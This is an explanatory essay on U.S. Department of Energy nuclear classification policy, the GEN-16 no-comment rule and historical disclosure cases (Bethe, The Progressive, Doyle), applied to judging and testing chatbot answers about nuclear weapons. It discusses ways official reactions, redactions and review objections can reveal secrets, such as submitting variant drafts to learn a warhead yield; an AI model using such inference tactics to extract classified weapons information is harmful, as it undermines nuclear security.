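A cleared historian at a laboratory is writing an unclassified article on the early weapons program. He wants to cite a well-known book that he believes contains a few classified details. GEN-16 allows this if the book is unmarked, the vast majority of it is unclassified, and the reference doesn't point to the classified part. He must also consult his local classification officer about which citations are acceptable.

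A plain entry in the bibliography meets these conditions, and the briefing says that it is not a comment. It tells readers only that a historian of nuclear weapons has read a famous book on the subject. But a footnote to the page containing the classified information is a comment, and so is a bibliography that lists only works containing such information, even if each entry would be harmless alone.

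The harder case is a footnote to a page that contains no secrets. The briefing says that this "may or may not be" a comment and refers the employee to the classification officer, without explaining why. If the historian cites the book for a technical statement, he tells readers that someone with access considers the book reliable on that point. Some readers will then trust the next page more as well.

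The article also needs a review, even if its citation is careful. According to the briefing, the classification officer must review any document in a classified subject area before its public release, even if the author is sure it contains nothing secret. If the historian has copied one of the book's details into his text, this review should catch it.

### A colleague shows a chatbot's answer

Suppose an uncleared laboratory employee asks a commercial chatbot a technical question about warheads, gets a confident answer, shows it to a cleared engineer at the same laboratory and asks whether it is correct. GEN-16 and the training briefing date from 2014, eight years before ChatGPT's release, and don't mention chatbots, but their rules settle several parts of this case.

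The engineer may read the answer, since reading is not a comment. Her colleague is not authorized, so if she suspects that the answer contains RD, she may not tell him that it is right or wrong, or that he should delete it because it is secret. A joke about how bad it is would also be a comment. If she often reassures him about harmless answers, he can infer from her silence that this one may be sensitive. Cleared staff may judge a model's answers in tests that the government organizes, but the engineer may not do so informally for her colleague.

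She also shouldn't type a correction into the chatbot, because she would be sending it to the company that runs the service, where few if any employees are likely to be cleared. If her colleague pastes the chatbot's answer into a laboratory report, the report needs a classification review, just as it would if he had copied it from a website.

It is unclear whether a chatbot's private answer counts as "open literature", the term that both GEN-16 and section 1045.65 use to set the scope of the no-comment rule. The regulation doesn't define the term, and DOE's two definitions lead to different answers.

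| Where the definition appears | What open literature means | Does a private chatbot answer qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum introducing GEN-16, Revision 2 | Resources in the public domain, and copyrighted resources that are publicly available | Probably not, since only the user and the company can see it |
| October 2014 training briefing | Information outside the federal government | Yes, if a private company runs the chatbot |

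The answer is arguably covered even under the narrower definition, because section 1045.65 refers to "information in the open literature", not documents. If the chatbot repeated a claim from a public website, the information is in the open literature even though the conversation isn't. The argument fails if the chatbot combined public facts into a claim that nobody has published. The engineer often can't tell which happened, because a chatbot may not name its sources, or may name the wrong ones.

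This uncertainty makes little difference to what she may say. Even if the no-comment rule doesn't cover the answer, she may not use what she learned at work to grade it for him. Telling him that a secret detail is correct would give him RD, which the Atomic Energy Act prohibits whether or not the detail has appeared in public.

Whether the chatbot's answer counts as open literature matters more for how the employee may handle a copy. GEN-16 lets employees save and forward unmarked material from the open literature, even if it contains secrets. If the answer is not open literature, she can't rely on that permission, and the answer is just a document she suspects is classified. According to UCOR's account of Order 475.2B, a derivative classifier must review existing unmarked documents that employees believe may contain classified information.

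A chatbot can print "Secret" at the top of its answer because old documents in its training data carry that marking. GEN-16 tells employees to treat a marked document as classified until the agency that produced it determines its status. The rule may not apply to a chatbot's answer, because no agency produced it and the bulletin's discussion of marked documents assumes that they came from the government. Still, an employee who ignored the marking would be taking a risk.

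The engineer doesn't have to resolve this herself, because the memorandum that introduced Revision 2 tells employees to contact their local classification officer about situations the bulletin doesn't address. She can tell her colleague that she doesn't discuss that type of information, then report the answer over a secure line. The classification officer can decide whether anyone should speak to the colleague about the copy on his computer, and what they can say without confirming that it contains anything sensitive.

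## Asking the Department for an answer

A cleared employee who isn't sure whether something is classified can ask her classification officer. People outside the government have no such officer, but they can write to DOE. Under Part 1045, anyone can ask about classification policy, propose that DOE declassify something, or request a declassification review of a government document. People can also request records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and authors can send DOE their texts before publishing them.

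An outsider can use these routes to find out whether DOE considers information releasable, but none of them requires DOE to say whether the information is correct.

| Route | Who decides | DOE's time limit | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about policy (section 1045.15) | Director, Office of Classification | "Every effort" to reply within 60 days | An explanation of the policy |
| Declassification proposal (section 1045.105) | Director, Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security (EHSS), jointly with the Department of Defense for FRD | None | A decision, in no set form |
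| FOIA request | Director, Office of Classification, for RD | Generally 20 working days under the Act | A government record with the secret parts removed |
| Mandatory declassification review | Director, Office of Classification, for RD | None in part 1045 | The same |
| Review of one's own text (section 1045.125) | Director, Office of Classification, or a DOE official with delegated authority | None | A finding on whether the text contains classified information |

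FOIA is a statute, but for RD the other routes depend on part 1045. If part 1045 expired under the Department of Energy's pending proposal, outsiders would lose the written procedures for asking about RD. DOE would have to request public comments before letting it expire.

### Releasable and accurate

A false statement can be unclassified. If a student's thesis names the wrong fuel for a well-known civilian reactor, DOE has no reason to keep the mistake secret and can clear the thesis without correcting it.

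DOE may also have to object to a false document. Suppose an author sends DOE five drafts that are identical except that each gives a different yield for the same stockpile warhead. If DOE objected only to the draft with the right yield, the author would learn the yield, so a careful reviewer would object to all five, including the four that are wrong.

The eCFR text lists seven criteria that DOE weighs when it decides whether to classify or declassify nuclear information. They include how widely known the information is, whether it would help terrorists or other countries, and whether publication would benefit the public, but not whether the information is true. Accuracy matters indirectly, because wrong information is less likely to help anyone build a weapon, but DOE can apply the criteria without telling an author whether she is right.

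Under Department of Energy bulletin GEN-16, a person who submits a document for review may learn its classification status, but not whether it is technically accurate. According to the Department's training briefing, accuracy includes whether something will work, so a reviewer can't warn the author that a design in her text won't work.

An outsider can still get some evidence of whether a claim is accurate. If DOE announces that it has declassified a fact, the announcement in effect confirms it. A released government record is weaker evidence, because it shows only what its author believed at the time. For example, a 1958 memorandum may contain an error that someone corrected in 1960, and the correction may still be secret.

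### Questions and proposals

Anyone may send a written question or comment to the Director of the Office of Classification, and the regulation prohibits retribution for doing so. This route covers DOE's "policies and procedures", not the status of a particular sentence. It would be suitable for asking whether a private chatbot conversation counts as open literature, which is unsettled, but not for asking DOE to check what the chatbot wrote.

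Some general questions don't require a letter, because the regulation lists subjects that DOE presumes to be RD or unclassified. DOE presumes that detailed weapon designs are RD, even for retired weapons, and that basic science and the general effects of nuclear explosions are unclassified. It can depart from these presumptions.

The Department of Energy's classification guides contain the detailed answers, but outsiders generally can't consult them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data* requires agencies to limit the guides to people with a need to know, even when a guide is not itself classified. The department's *Classification Policy, Guidance & Reports* web page does list the governing statutes, regulations and bulletins.

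An outsider who thinks that something should no longer be secret can submit a written declassification proposal, which must describe the information and may give a reason. The EHSS director considers proposals "on an ongoing basis", with no deadline and no stated right of appeal. If cleared people challenge a classification, however, the agency must give them an initial response within 60 days, and they can appeal if it has not responded within 180. DOE must also keep a system for tracking their proposals, but the regulation doesn't require this for proposals from the public.

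A proposal is also an awkward way to find out whether something is secret, because the proposer has to assume that it is. If DOE replied that the information was already unclassified, she would have her answer. If DOE declined to declassify it, she could infer that it was secret, and so could anyone she told. The regulation doesn't specify what DOE must write back, so DOE can send a reply that doesn't reveal whether the information is secret.

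### Requests for government records

FOIA and mandatory declassification review apply to records the government already has. A person who requests a mandatory review must describe the document well enough for DOE to find it with reasonable effort. Reviewers then go through it line by line, remove what is still classified, and release the rest unless another law protects it. Both kinds of request can involve fees. DOE introduced them for mandatory reviews in its 2018 rule because requests had increased significantly.

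DOE can answer without a new review if it has reviewed the same information within the past two years. It can also refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists if the document's existence is classified. It doesn't accept requests for mandatory review of engineering and design documents on nuclear weapons that contain RD, unless they also contain ordinary national security information. DOE added this exclusion in 2018, explaining that reviewing these documents took a great deal of work and released very little. Part 1045 has no matching exclusion for FOIA requests, but DOE would probably withhold most of such a document.

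A requester has 90 days to appeal a FOIA denial and 60 days to appeal the result of a mandatory review. FOIA appeals go to DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals, although the regulation names the EHSS director as the appeal authority for RD. Appeals of mandatory reviews go to the EHSS director, whose office includes the Office of Classification. For ordinary national security information, the director has 60 working days to act, and the requester can then turn to an interagency panel. The panel can't review decisions about RD, and the regulation sets no deadline for RD appeals, but a FOIA requester can still sue.

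The advantage of an appeal over a direct proposal is that DOE must consider whether the withheld information is a candidate for declassification. If DOE then starts a declassification proposal, it must also tell the requester that more may be released.

In practice, FOIA requests can take years. E&E News reported in 2025 that DOE was short of staff and expected 5,000 requests. To reduce its backlog that year, the department told people who had filed requests with its headquarters before October 2024 that it would stop processing their requests unless they confirmed by 15 September 2025 that they were still interested. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, received one of these messages about a request it had filed more than two and a half years earlier. POGO, a government watchdog group, objected that the Act doesn't let an agency withhold records because of its own delay.

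The notice didn't apply to requests made to NNSA or DOE's field sites, and it covered all subjects, so it doesn't show how long a request for weapons records takes. But requests that require a classification review are unlikely to be quick. DOE posts redacted versions of the classified documents it has reviewed on a public website, OpenNet, so a requester may find that the document they want is already available there.

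### Submitting a text for review

Under section 1045.125, "any person" who has material that potentially contains RD and intends to release it publicly must have DOE review it first. Read literally, this would require a journalist who suspects her own article contains RD to submit it. But DOE wrote in 2018 that the regulation applies to federal agencies and private entities with access to RD. People without clearances therefore generally treat submission as voluntary, though the regulation's wording leaves this open to dispute.

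The section puts the duty on the person with the document and sets no deadline for DOE. But if an agency's classifier can't find guidance on something and refers it to the Office of Classification, the director must determine within 30 days whether it is already classified. If the information is new, the director must report a decision within 90 days of receiving the material.

DOE may give the result of a review only to the submitter, so a journal editor who calls to check that an article has passed should get no confirmation. GEN-16 doesn't bind the author, who can announce that DOE found nothing classified, but her readers can't confirm this with DOE.

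Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can decide to classify the author's work, so a reviewer's objection doesn't classify it. If either does classify it, DOE must publish a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The notice doesn't have to reveal any details, including whose work it was or what it was about.

The regulation doesn't settle what happens if a private author independently writes down a fact that DOE's guides already list as secret. DOE could argue that the fact is RD whoever writes it, since the statutory definition covers "all data" on the subject. The author could reply that the regulation requires a written decision from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary for anything privately generated.

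### What the submitter risks

The Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to disclose RD with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. An author who submits a text to DOE and publishes it despite the department's objection will find it harder to argue that she had no such reason. The government may also ask a court to stop publication, as it did with the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979.

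She may also have trouble storing the text. Until it is reviewed, material that potentially contains RD must be marked and protected at the highest level it might need. A university office usually has no approved safe or classified computer, and the text may already be in several people's email. If she believes the text may contain RD, she has reason to worry about these copies before she writes to DOE. If DOE confirms that it does, she can expect questions about who has them.

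An author who asks the Department for an answer is more likely to face delay than prosecution. She can wait indefinitely for a reply, and part 1045 gives an uncleared author no specific appeal against an objection to her own text. She can submit a declassification proposal, but the Department has no deadline for answering that either. The promise of no retribution covers questions and comments about policy, but the regulation doesn't repeat that promise for people who submit documents.

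Publishing without review is also risky. A leak doesn't automatically declassify anything, so an author can disclose RD by repeating what she found on a public website. She may judge that risk small if she is writing about reactor safety and much larger if she is writing about warhead design.

### A university group with 50 model answers

Suppose a university group without security clearances asks a commercial chatbot 50 nuclear questions and wants to publish the chatbot's answers, with a grade for each. Twenty answers concern civilian reactors and the general effects of nuclear explosions, 18 concern the history of American tests and weapons deployments, and 12 concern how weapons work. The group wants to know which answers it may publish, which are correct, and whether any would help someone build a weapon.

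The group begins by writing to the Director of the Office of Classification. Within about two months, if all goes well, the director explains the presumptions in the regulation. The 20 answers on reactors and general effects probably raise no classification problem, but the group can't be certain of any particular answer. The director doesn't grade the answers, and a wrong answer about reactor safety would be as publishable as a correct one.

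A declassification proposal does little for the group because the group doesn't know which answers contain secrets. It could ask DOE to declassify the subject of one doubtful answer, such as whether the United States kept weapons in a certain country, arguing that the matter is too old and too widely known to protect. If DOE agreed, the group could grade that answer, but this would settle only one of 50, after a wait of unknown length.

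FOIA and mandatory review are more useful for the 18 historical answers. The chatbot's answers aren't government records, so the group can't have them reviewed this way, but it can request old documents on the same subjects, some of which may support or contradict an answer. Where DOE has blacked out the relevant line, the group learns that the line is sensitive, but not whether the chatbot was right. For the 12 answers about how weapons work, the most relevant documents are largely closed to mandatory review, and a FOIA request would probably return pages of deletions.

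The group finally submits all 50 answers for review. If DOE finds nothing classified, the group can publish them with much less legal risk, but all 50 could still be wrong. The group would still have no answer key (the answers taken as correct when a test is graded), so its published grades would depend on its own judgment and public sources. DOE's finding also wouldn't mean the answers are harmless, because unclassified information can help someone do harm, and a reviewer applying classification guides doesn't measure how much.

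Suppose instead that DOE objects to four answers. The group can remove them and publish the other 46, but if it also publishes all 50 questions, readers will see which four answers are missing. There are 230,300 ways to choose four answers out of 50. If a reader had thought every combination equally likely, the gaps would give her about 18 bits of information about what DOE considers secret. To avoid this, the group would have to withhold the four questions as well, and perhaps some harmless ones to disguise the gaps.

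DOE might also object to the collection as a whole. Under the regulation, unclassified facts can become classified when someone combines them, and a large number of similar items can become classified through their selection, arrangement or completeness. When DOE classifies a document for the second reason, it never marks the individual parts, so the group might not learn which answers to remove.

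None of this would let the group report how often the chatbot is right about nuclear weapons, or how dangerous its correct answers are. Cleared people can judge such answers when a developer has a special arrangement with NNSA, but an ordinary request for review doesn't create one. If the developer updates the chatbot and the group collects 50 new answers, the group has to submit again because DOE's earlier finding doesn't cover them.

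## What past cases show about official silence

Officials who say nothing about a public claim can still show what they think of it through their actions. American officials have cut passages from one magazine, sued another, and disciplined an analyst over an essay his own laboratory had cleared. Outsiders saw these actions, or heard about them from the people affected, and tried to work out the reasons.

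During the Second World War, the Office of Censorship sent *Life* magazine a telegram warning that some subjects, including uranium and atomic energy, had become secret. Gerard Piel, then a reporter at *Life*, later said that he treated it as a reading list, according to the historian Alfred McCoy's 2020 article in Scientific American. The censors had to name the subjects so that editors would know what to avoid, but this also let a curious reporter know what to study.

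### Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb

Piel relaunched *Scientific American* in 1948, and in 1950 it ran a four-part series on the hydrogen bomb, which the president had just decided to build. Hans Bethe, a Cornell physicist who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote the second part for the April issue. He had circulated his draft among colleagues, so the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran the weapons program, had seen it. The AEC telegraphed the magazine to stop publication, but the presses were already running.

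Piel asked what the objections were. According to McCoy, the AEC replied that any details could compromise national security. After a closed-door meeting, the AEC let the article appear with some "ritual deletions". Its security officers agreed to burn the 3,000 copies already printed after Piel's business partner suggested that someone might piece shredded copies back together.

The censorship did not stay secret. Piel worried that someone at the AEC would leak the affair to Senator Joseph McCarthy, so he called the *New York Times*, which put the story on its front page on 1 April. The magazine had also announced that the AEC had directed the deletions, according to *H-Bomb Flash Could Kill In 40-Mile Circle*, a report in a New Zealand newspaper datelined New York, 31 March.

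Most readers learned only that Bethe had written something the AEC wanted destroyed. Colleagues who still had his draft could compare it with the printed article and find every sentence the AEC had removed. Physics Today's *H-Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950) reports Piel's account that some of those sentences repeated information that was already public. The AEC may still have had a reason to cut them, since Bethe's authority would have made them more credible. But the cuts also showed anyone with both versions which published statements the AEC cared about.

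At about the same time, the AEC ordered its scientists not to discuss even the unclassified technical aspects of the hydrogen bomb. Judging from a short notice in *Physics Today*, it probably feared that people would think it had approved their remarks. The AEC soon withdrew the order's wording, but the order apparently stood. Outsiders learn less from a general ban like this than from deletions, because a ban doesn't single out any sentence. The order also kept the best-informed people out of a public argument about whether to build the weapon.

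The deleted passages don't seem to have come out with the story, so in that respect the AEC got what it wanted, but only because Piel accepted the cuts. An editor refused 29 years later, and the result was very different.

### The *Progressive* case

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. On 27 February the managing editor, Samuel Day, sent DOE a copy and asked the department to verify its technical accuracy. The trial judge's findings of fact describe what happened next (Warren 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*).

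DOE's general counsel telephoned the magazine's editors on 1 March and told them that the article contained Restricted Data (RD) and that publishing it would injure the United States and give other nations an advantage. The next day Duane Sewell, an assistant secretary, told them in person that it would help foreign countries develop thermonuclear technology, and offered to help them rewrite the secret parts. Neither man is recorded as saying that the article was accurate. But a badly wrong article would hardly help a foreign weapons program, so the editors could already infer much of the answer Day had asked for from these warnings.

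On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless the government got a court order. The government sued the next day. Until then DOE had given its opinion to only a few people in Madison, but the lawsuit made it public.

The lawsuit also forced the government to explain its objection to Morland's article. American courts almost never stop a publication in advance, so the government had to show that this one would cause grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm. To do that, its lawyers had to persuade the judge that the article would help a country trying to build the weapon, which meant arguing that Morland was largely right.

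The secretaries of state and defense both stated that publication would make thermonuclear proliferation more likely. Bethe, now a witness for the government, wrote that sizeable portions of the text described the essential design and operation of thermonuclear weapons, and that the concepts were "not expressed or revealed in the public literature". Few people's word on the subject would have carried more weight, and Warren repeated his statement in a public opinion. Theodore Postol, who gave an affidavit for the magazine, had used Bethe's 1950 article as a source.

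The magazine argued that Morland had only gathered what any diligent person could find, and that other nations had the same information or could get it. The government agreed that some of the information was public but said the article contained a core that nobody had published. It also argued that public facts, even declassified ones, can become secret when someone combines them.

Warren sided with the government. He reasoned that Morland had needed skill to pick out the relevant information and to ask the right questions or make the right guesses. He compared this with the work of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life*. He didn't think the article would let anybody build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys".

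The comparison with Taylor also supports the other side, because a foreign government with skilled people could find the answer too. Warren accepted that other countries might eventually work it out, but thought the delay could matter a great deal with weapons like these.

The judge then gave the clearest confirmation in the case, finding that public sources suggested a number of possible designs but that "nowhere in the public domain is there a correct description" of the type the United States used. He also found Morland's article more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than anything yet published. Anyone weighing the rival accounts could now learn from a federal judge's findings that none of them was correct and that an editor in Madison had a better one.

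The finding is weaker evidence than it looks. Warren was not a weapons scientist, and he decided the matter from affidavits 17 days after his first order. He had considered appointing his own experts but thought they would only add to the conflicting opinions. An article can also be better than others and still contain mistakes. If he was wrong about the article, scientists with security clearances were not free to correct him in the newspapers.

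Warren didn't want to issue the injunction. He offered the two sides a panel of five mediators, including weapons scientists and media representatives, who would get security clearances and discuss the deletions in private. A settlement would have kept much of the argument about accuracy out of public view. The parties did not agree, and Warren issued the injunction.

The government then tried to suppress more than the original article, as First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* describes. Warren answered the magazine's request to lift the injunction in a classified opinion that the defendants could not read. Physicists at DOE's Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn naming published sources that revealed the secret. DOE classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it.

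Classifying that letter was probably a worse mistake than the lawsuit. The physicists had listed documents anyone could read, and without an official response the list would have been only their opinion. By classifying the letter, DOE signaled to readers that the list was worth following.

A private citizen, Charles Hansen, then disclosed the secret in a letter to another senator. One newspaper printed it, several others threatened to, and the government dropped its case. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, records the dismissal on 1 October, and Morland's article appeared in November. DOE remained interested in Hansen, and a heavily censored 1982 assessment of him was later released under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA).

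The court orders kept the article out of print for less than seven months, but the government's confirmation of its accuracy was permanent. If DOE had ignored Day's letter, the article would have appeared that spring with everything in it that DOE thought dangerous, but as the unverified work of a freelancer, and many readers would have doubted it. Officials who believed the article could speed up a foreign bomb program had a real reason to sue, and they couldn't have known that newspapers would print the letters. Still, suing an editor who wanted to prove that secrecy didn't work was a poor choice, because if the government lost, the article would be both published and confirmed.

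### The openness program of the 1990s

Under Hazel O'Leary, DOE tried the opposite of its no-comment policy, choosing subjects and publishing official accounts of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Selected Energy Department Documents on Secrecy and Security Policy* lists a 1996 history of American plutonium production, acquisition and use from 1944 to 1994, a January 1997 public guide to the openness program, and two editions of DOE's catalog of declassification decisions since 1946.

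An official history of this kind confirms many facts at once, but DOE chooses which ones and can weigh the harm beforehand. Once DOE has released a fact, a refusal to comment on it reveals nothing more. Employees can answer questions about the released facts, and outsiders can check other people's claims against them.

Parts of the disclosure policy lasted. DOE updated the plutonium history in 2012, and by 2015 it had published yearly totals for the nuclear stockpile through 2014, although the Pentagon had opposed declassifying stockpile information in December 2000. A companion report on highly enriched uranium, dated January 2001, is available only with redactions.

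Openness also drew political criticism. In 1999 a congressional committee investigating Chinese espionage complained that Los Alamos gave visitors a booklet about thermonuclear weapons. The committee reproduced a picture that DOE had approved as unclassified, according to the historian of nuclear secrecy Alex Wellerstein (*Did Sandia use a thermonuclear secondary in a product logo?*, 2024). Officials can get into trouble for releasing something that was never secret, which gives reviewers a reason to withhold harmless material.

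Meanwhile, DOE was searching public files for secrets that other agencies had released by mistake. By May 2007, it had sent Congress 25 reports on these releases. For one report, reviewers went through more than 150,000 pages at the National Archives and found RD on 16 pages and Formerly Restricted Data on another 99, according to the Federation of American Scientists. These pages most often concerned the locations of old weapons storage depots, though some concerned weapon design. The government withdrew all 115 from public access.

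Withdrawing a page is also visible. A researcher who copied a file before the review can compare the copy with what is left and see exactly which pages the reviewers took. Someone without an earlier copy learns only how many pages were secret and roughly what they were about. DOE presumably judged that few people had earlier copies and that leaving the pages in the file would be worse.

Declassification is also hard to reverse, which gives DOE good reason to be slow in releasing information. In August 2011 it asked Congress to amend the Atomic Energy Act so that it could reclassify Restricted Data.

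### The essay by James Doyle

James Doyle, a political scientist, had worked at Los Alamos since 1997. In his spare time he wrote an essay for the British journal *Survival* arguing that nuclear deterrence was a myth and that the United States should seek to abolish nuclear weapons. The laboratory's classification office cleared it for unlimited release on 29 January 2013, and it appeared online a few days later. On 6 February the chief classification officer, Daniel Gerth, decided that part of it was classified.

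At a meeting the next day, Gerth overruled several trained classifiers who thought the essay was unclassified. DOE's Office of Classification and the State Department both upheld his decision, according to the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *In the matter of James E. Doyle* (2014). The laboratory suspended Doyle's clearance for a month, withheld a day's pay and searched his home computer for drafts. According to his editor in the Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons lab employee fired after publishing scathing critique* (2014), the laboratory made no effort to have the essay withdrawn.

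Nobody in the government said what the secret was. The Office of Hearings and Appeals, which rejected Doyle's complaint of retaliation, avoided even naming the essay. Outsiders worked it out from details that officials had left in.

| Clue | Where it came from | What it suggested |
|---|---|---|
| The article appeared in "an international journal" in early February 2013 | Appeal decision, June 2014 | The *Survival* essay, the only one of Doyle's that fitted |
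| The dispute concerned bulletin WPN-136 | The same decision | A secret about another country, since a DOE circular gave the bulletin's subject as foreign nuclear capabilities |
| The State Department agreed that the information was classified | The same decision | A diplomatic secret, since that department has no authority over RD |
| The essay referred to only one sensitive foreign program | The essay | Israel's |

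Steven Aftergood, who directed the Federation of American Scientists' secrecy project, inferred that the offense was a passing reference to Israel's nuclear weapons. In the Center for Public Integrity's *The 47-year-old nuclear elephant in the room* (2014), he said he was certain of it. Israel is widely believed to have such weapons but has never acknowledged them, and American officials do not acknowledge them either.

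In August 2015, DOE released WPN-136 to Grant Smith, a researcher who had requested it under FOIA. The department redacted most of the text but left the title, "Guidance on Release of Information Relating to the Potential for an Israeli Nuclear Capability". When Smith appealed, DOE argued that releasing the rest would help people work out secrets by comparing it with declassified information, according to the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *In the Matter of Grant F. Smith* (2016). The title doesn't confirm that Israel has nuclear weapons or that Doyle's reference to them was what Gerth objected to, but little doubt remains about the second point.

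Before the investigation, the reference was a few words in an essay of more than 8,000, about something most readers of *Survival* took for granted. The laboratory drew wide attention to it by punishing the author. Doyle argued that the laboratory should have followed GEN-16, DOE's no-comment bulletin, and asked for the same treatment it had given another document. But GEN-16 mainly governs how cleared people respond to what others have published. The head of DOE's Office of Classification replied that readers will infer that an author identified as a laboratory employee is drawing on what he learned with his clearance. That concern is reasonable in general but was weaker here, because the laboratory had cleared the essay, which was printed with a note that the views were Doyle's own.

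Uneven enforcement did more harm to DOE's position. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Allegations Concerning Information Protection at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2015) doesn't name Doyle, but it describes an article with the same history. The inspectors found that the classification officer had failed to distribute a bulletin on time, and that analysts had twice judged the article unclassified without the guidance they needed. One analyst complained that the officer hadn't explained why he classified one article but not others on the same subject.

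In *Doyle Whistleblower Case*, a letter to the energy secretary, Doyle (2015) alleged that the same officer had cleared the same information in a laboratory magazine in April 2013. The inspectors' spokeswoman told the Center for Public Integrity (2015) that they did not try to determine whether the essay should have been classified. Gerth called the inspectors' report technically inaccurate.

Los Alamos dismissed Doyle on 8 July 2014, a day after the Center for Public Integrity asked the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) about the case. The laboratory said it laid him off for budget reasons, but Doyle called it retaliation. A DOE official wrote to his lawyer that the department would not tolerate dismissals over views in scholarly publications, and NNSA's head asked for an investigation, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2014). Doyle wrote in August 2015 that the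 investigation had never taken place. That month the laboratory's contractor asked DOE to dismiss his complaint, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Files Motion to Dismiss James Doyle Whistleblower Case*. Even if the budget was the real reason, the timing of the dismissal led many outsiders to read it as a comment on the essay.

Whether U.S. silence about Israel's nuclear weapons worked depends on its purpose. If the government wanted to hide the belief that Israel has them, it failed in the late 1970s, when the CIA accidentally released a 1974 assessment that Israel had produced nuclear weapons. The official in charge said the censors had misunderstood his instructions, withholding what he meant to release and releasing some of what he meant to withhold. But in 1969 Henry Kissinger had described a different aim to President Nixon, to keep Israeli possession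 from becoming "an established international fact". Gary Samore, a former adviser to President Obama, gave a similar reason, warning that an open declaration could push Arab states and Iran to build weapons.

By that standard, the silence has largely held. Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Why the U.S. should start telling the whole truth about Israeli nukes*, which discusses a *Washington Post* article calling for an end to the policy, still described WPN-136 as stopping government employees from speaking publicly. A retired head of DOE's classification work, who remembered seeing a two-cubic-foot stack of documents on the subject, once requested information about it. DOE replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that any existed, which kept nothing secret from him but avoided an official acknowledgment.

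### Images and redactions

In a 2024 post, Wellerstein described a software logo that the government had released without explanation. He noticed it in a 2007 slide presentation from Sandia National Laboratories, one of the weapons laboratories. The logo, for a modeling program, seemed to show the inside of a thermonuclear warhead. He found the same picture in at least half a dozen presentations on a government website. DOE's approved diagram of such a weapon is almost empty, so the logo was far more suggestive than anything he expected to see.

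He thought a leak was nearly impossible, because reviewers would have had to miss an obvious problem repeatedly for years, including in a presentation given abroad. He also dismissed the idea that someone had released a secret on purpose. The reviewers therefore probably considered the logo unclassified, and if so, it could not be an accurate picture of a warhead, because they would have stopped one. This inference from official approval works much like an inference from official silence.

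The argument depends on the assumption that reviewers rarely repeat the same mistake. In a comment on the post, Pavel Podvig asked whether the first approval might have been an error that everyone afterward took for granted. Wellerstein replied that somebody would at least have changed the logo. He later found a version of the image in a 2014 article, where the caption called it an "intentionally simplified" representation of a nuclear weapon body. The caption supports his conclusion, though he still couldn't explain why DOE would approve a picture that looked so much like a secret.

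Wellerstein thought deliberate disinformation was unlikely, partly because the laboratories are cautious and rule-bound, and partly because false information can backfire. Someone may notice the lie and look harder at the subject, and even an inaccurate picture can help narrow down what the truth might be. He argues that the agencies prefer to say nothing at all.

Cheryl Rofer, a commenter who had worked on declassification, wrote that she had a policy of not commenting on weapon design and told him that his guess was as good as hers. She thought the logo resembled drawings based on Morland's, but she doubted that Sandia would use them, because some people would still take that as a stamp of approval 45 years after the *Progressive* case.

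Redactions can also mislead. NNSA released a study of plutonium weapon cores that was marked unclassified but had every word redacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* suggested that the study might undermine NNSA's case for producing new cores, since the agency would otherwise want to publish it. That is possible, but the redaction is weak evidence for it, because cautious reviewers could have blacked out a favorable study too. Wellerstein's *How not to redact a warhead* (2021) explains that reviewers work from a guide and their own judgment, so two of them may redact the same page differently. When Wellerstein requested one of DOE's guides to weapons information, the copy he received had even elementary terms removed, although it apparently included examples of what officials may say in public.

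### The cases that never become public

These cases are a biased sample, because they became known only when someone sued, complained, requested records or noticed something odd. Claims that officials ignore leave no such record. Books and websites often make claims about nuclear weapons, the government almost never goes to court over them, and readers get no official hint about which are right. If the policy stopped a foreign government from choosing between two published accounts, outsiders would not see it.

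The public can partly see a few cases where official silence worked. The DOE Office of Inspector General also described a Los Alamos employee who unknowingly presented classified information at a large public function because his manager hadn't received the latest bulletin. About two months later, an analyst determined that the information was classified. The inspectors didn't name the speaker, the event or the subject. In 2015 NNSA fined Sandia's contractor $577,500 over classified information, some of it about weapon design, in 13 slides of an employee's presentation (Bradley and Tabirian, 2015, *Sandia Fined Over $577K For Unauthorized Disclosure of Classified Information*). Anyone who identified the presentation would learn that it contained real secrets, but the size of the fine doesn't help anyone find it.

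Outsiders could identify Doyle's essay because officials had published the month, the kind of journal and the number of a bulletin. Each detail was harmless by itself. An agency can discipline people and still protect the information if it publishes nothing that connects the punishment to a particular text. This is difficult when the person punished is free to talk to reporters, and close to impossible in a public trial. Sometimes the law also requires an announcement. In June 2001 a DOE notice in the *Federal Register* said that the department had classified privately generated information on an isotope separation process, and named the process, SILEX.

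The case for silence also has a weakness, because nobody outside the government can count how often silence has worked. If no foreign program ever benefited from a published claim, the reason might be that officials kept quiet, that the claim was wrong, or that no country wanted to use it. Only people with access to the classified record and to intelligence on foreign programs could try to tell which explanation is right, and they could not publish much of what they found without confirming which claims were true.

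## Testing a model with public information only

Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot about nuclear weapons and publish the replies. Turning this into a test requires questions, an answer key, and graders who can apply the key. The no-comment policy doesn't stop uncleared people from producing any of these, but it bars the people who know the answers from helping in public.

### Questions, an answer key and graders

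An uncleared engineer can write questions from textbooks, journals and declassified reports, but she doesn't know which missing facts would delay a real weapons program, so she may test well-known facts instead of important ones. A cleared scientist could choose better questions, but a list of the ones he considered important would point readers toward secrets, just as a folder of only the articles that contain secrets would under GEN-16.

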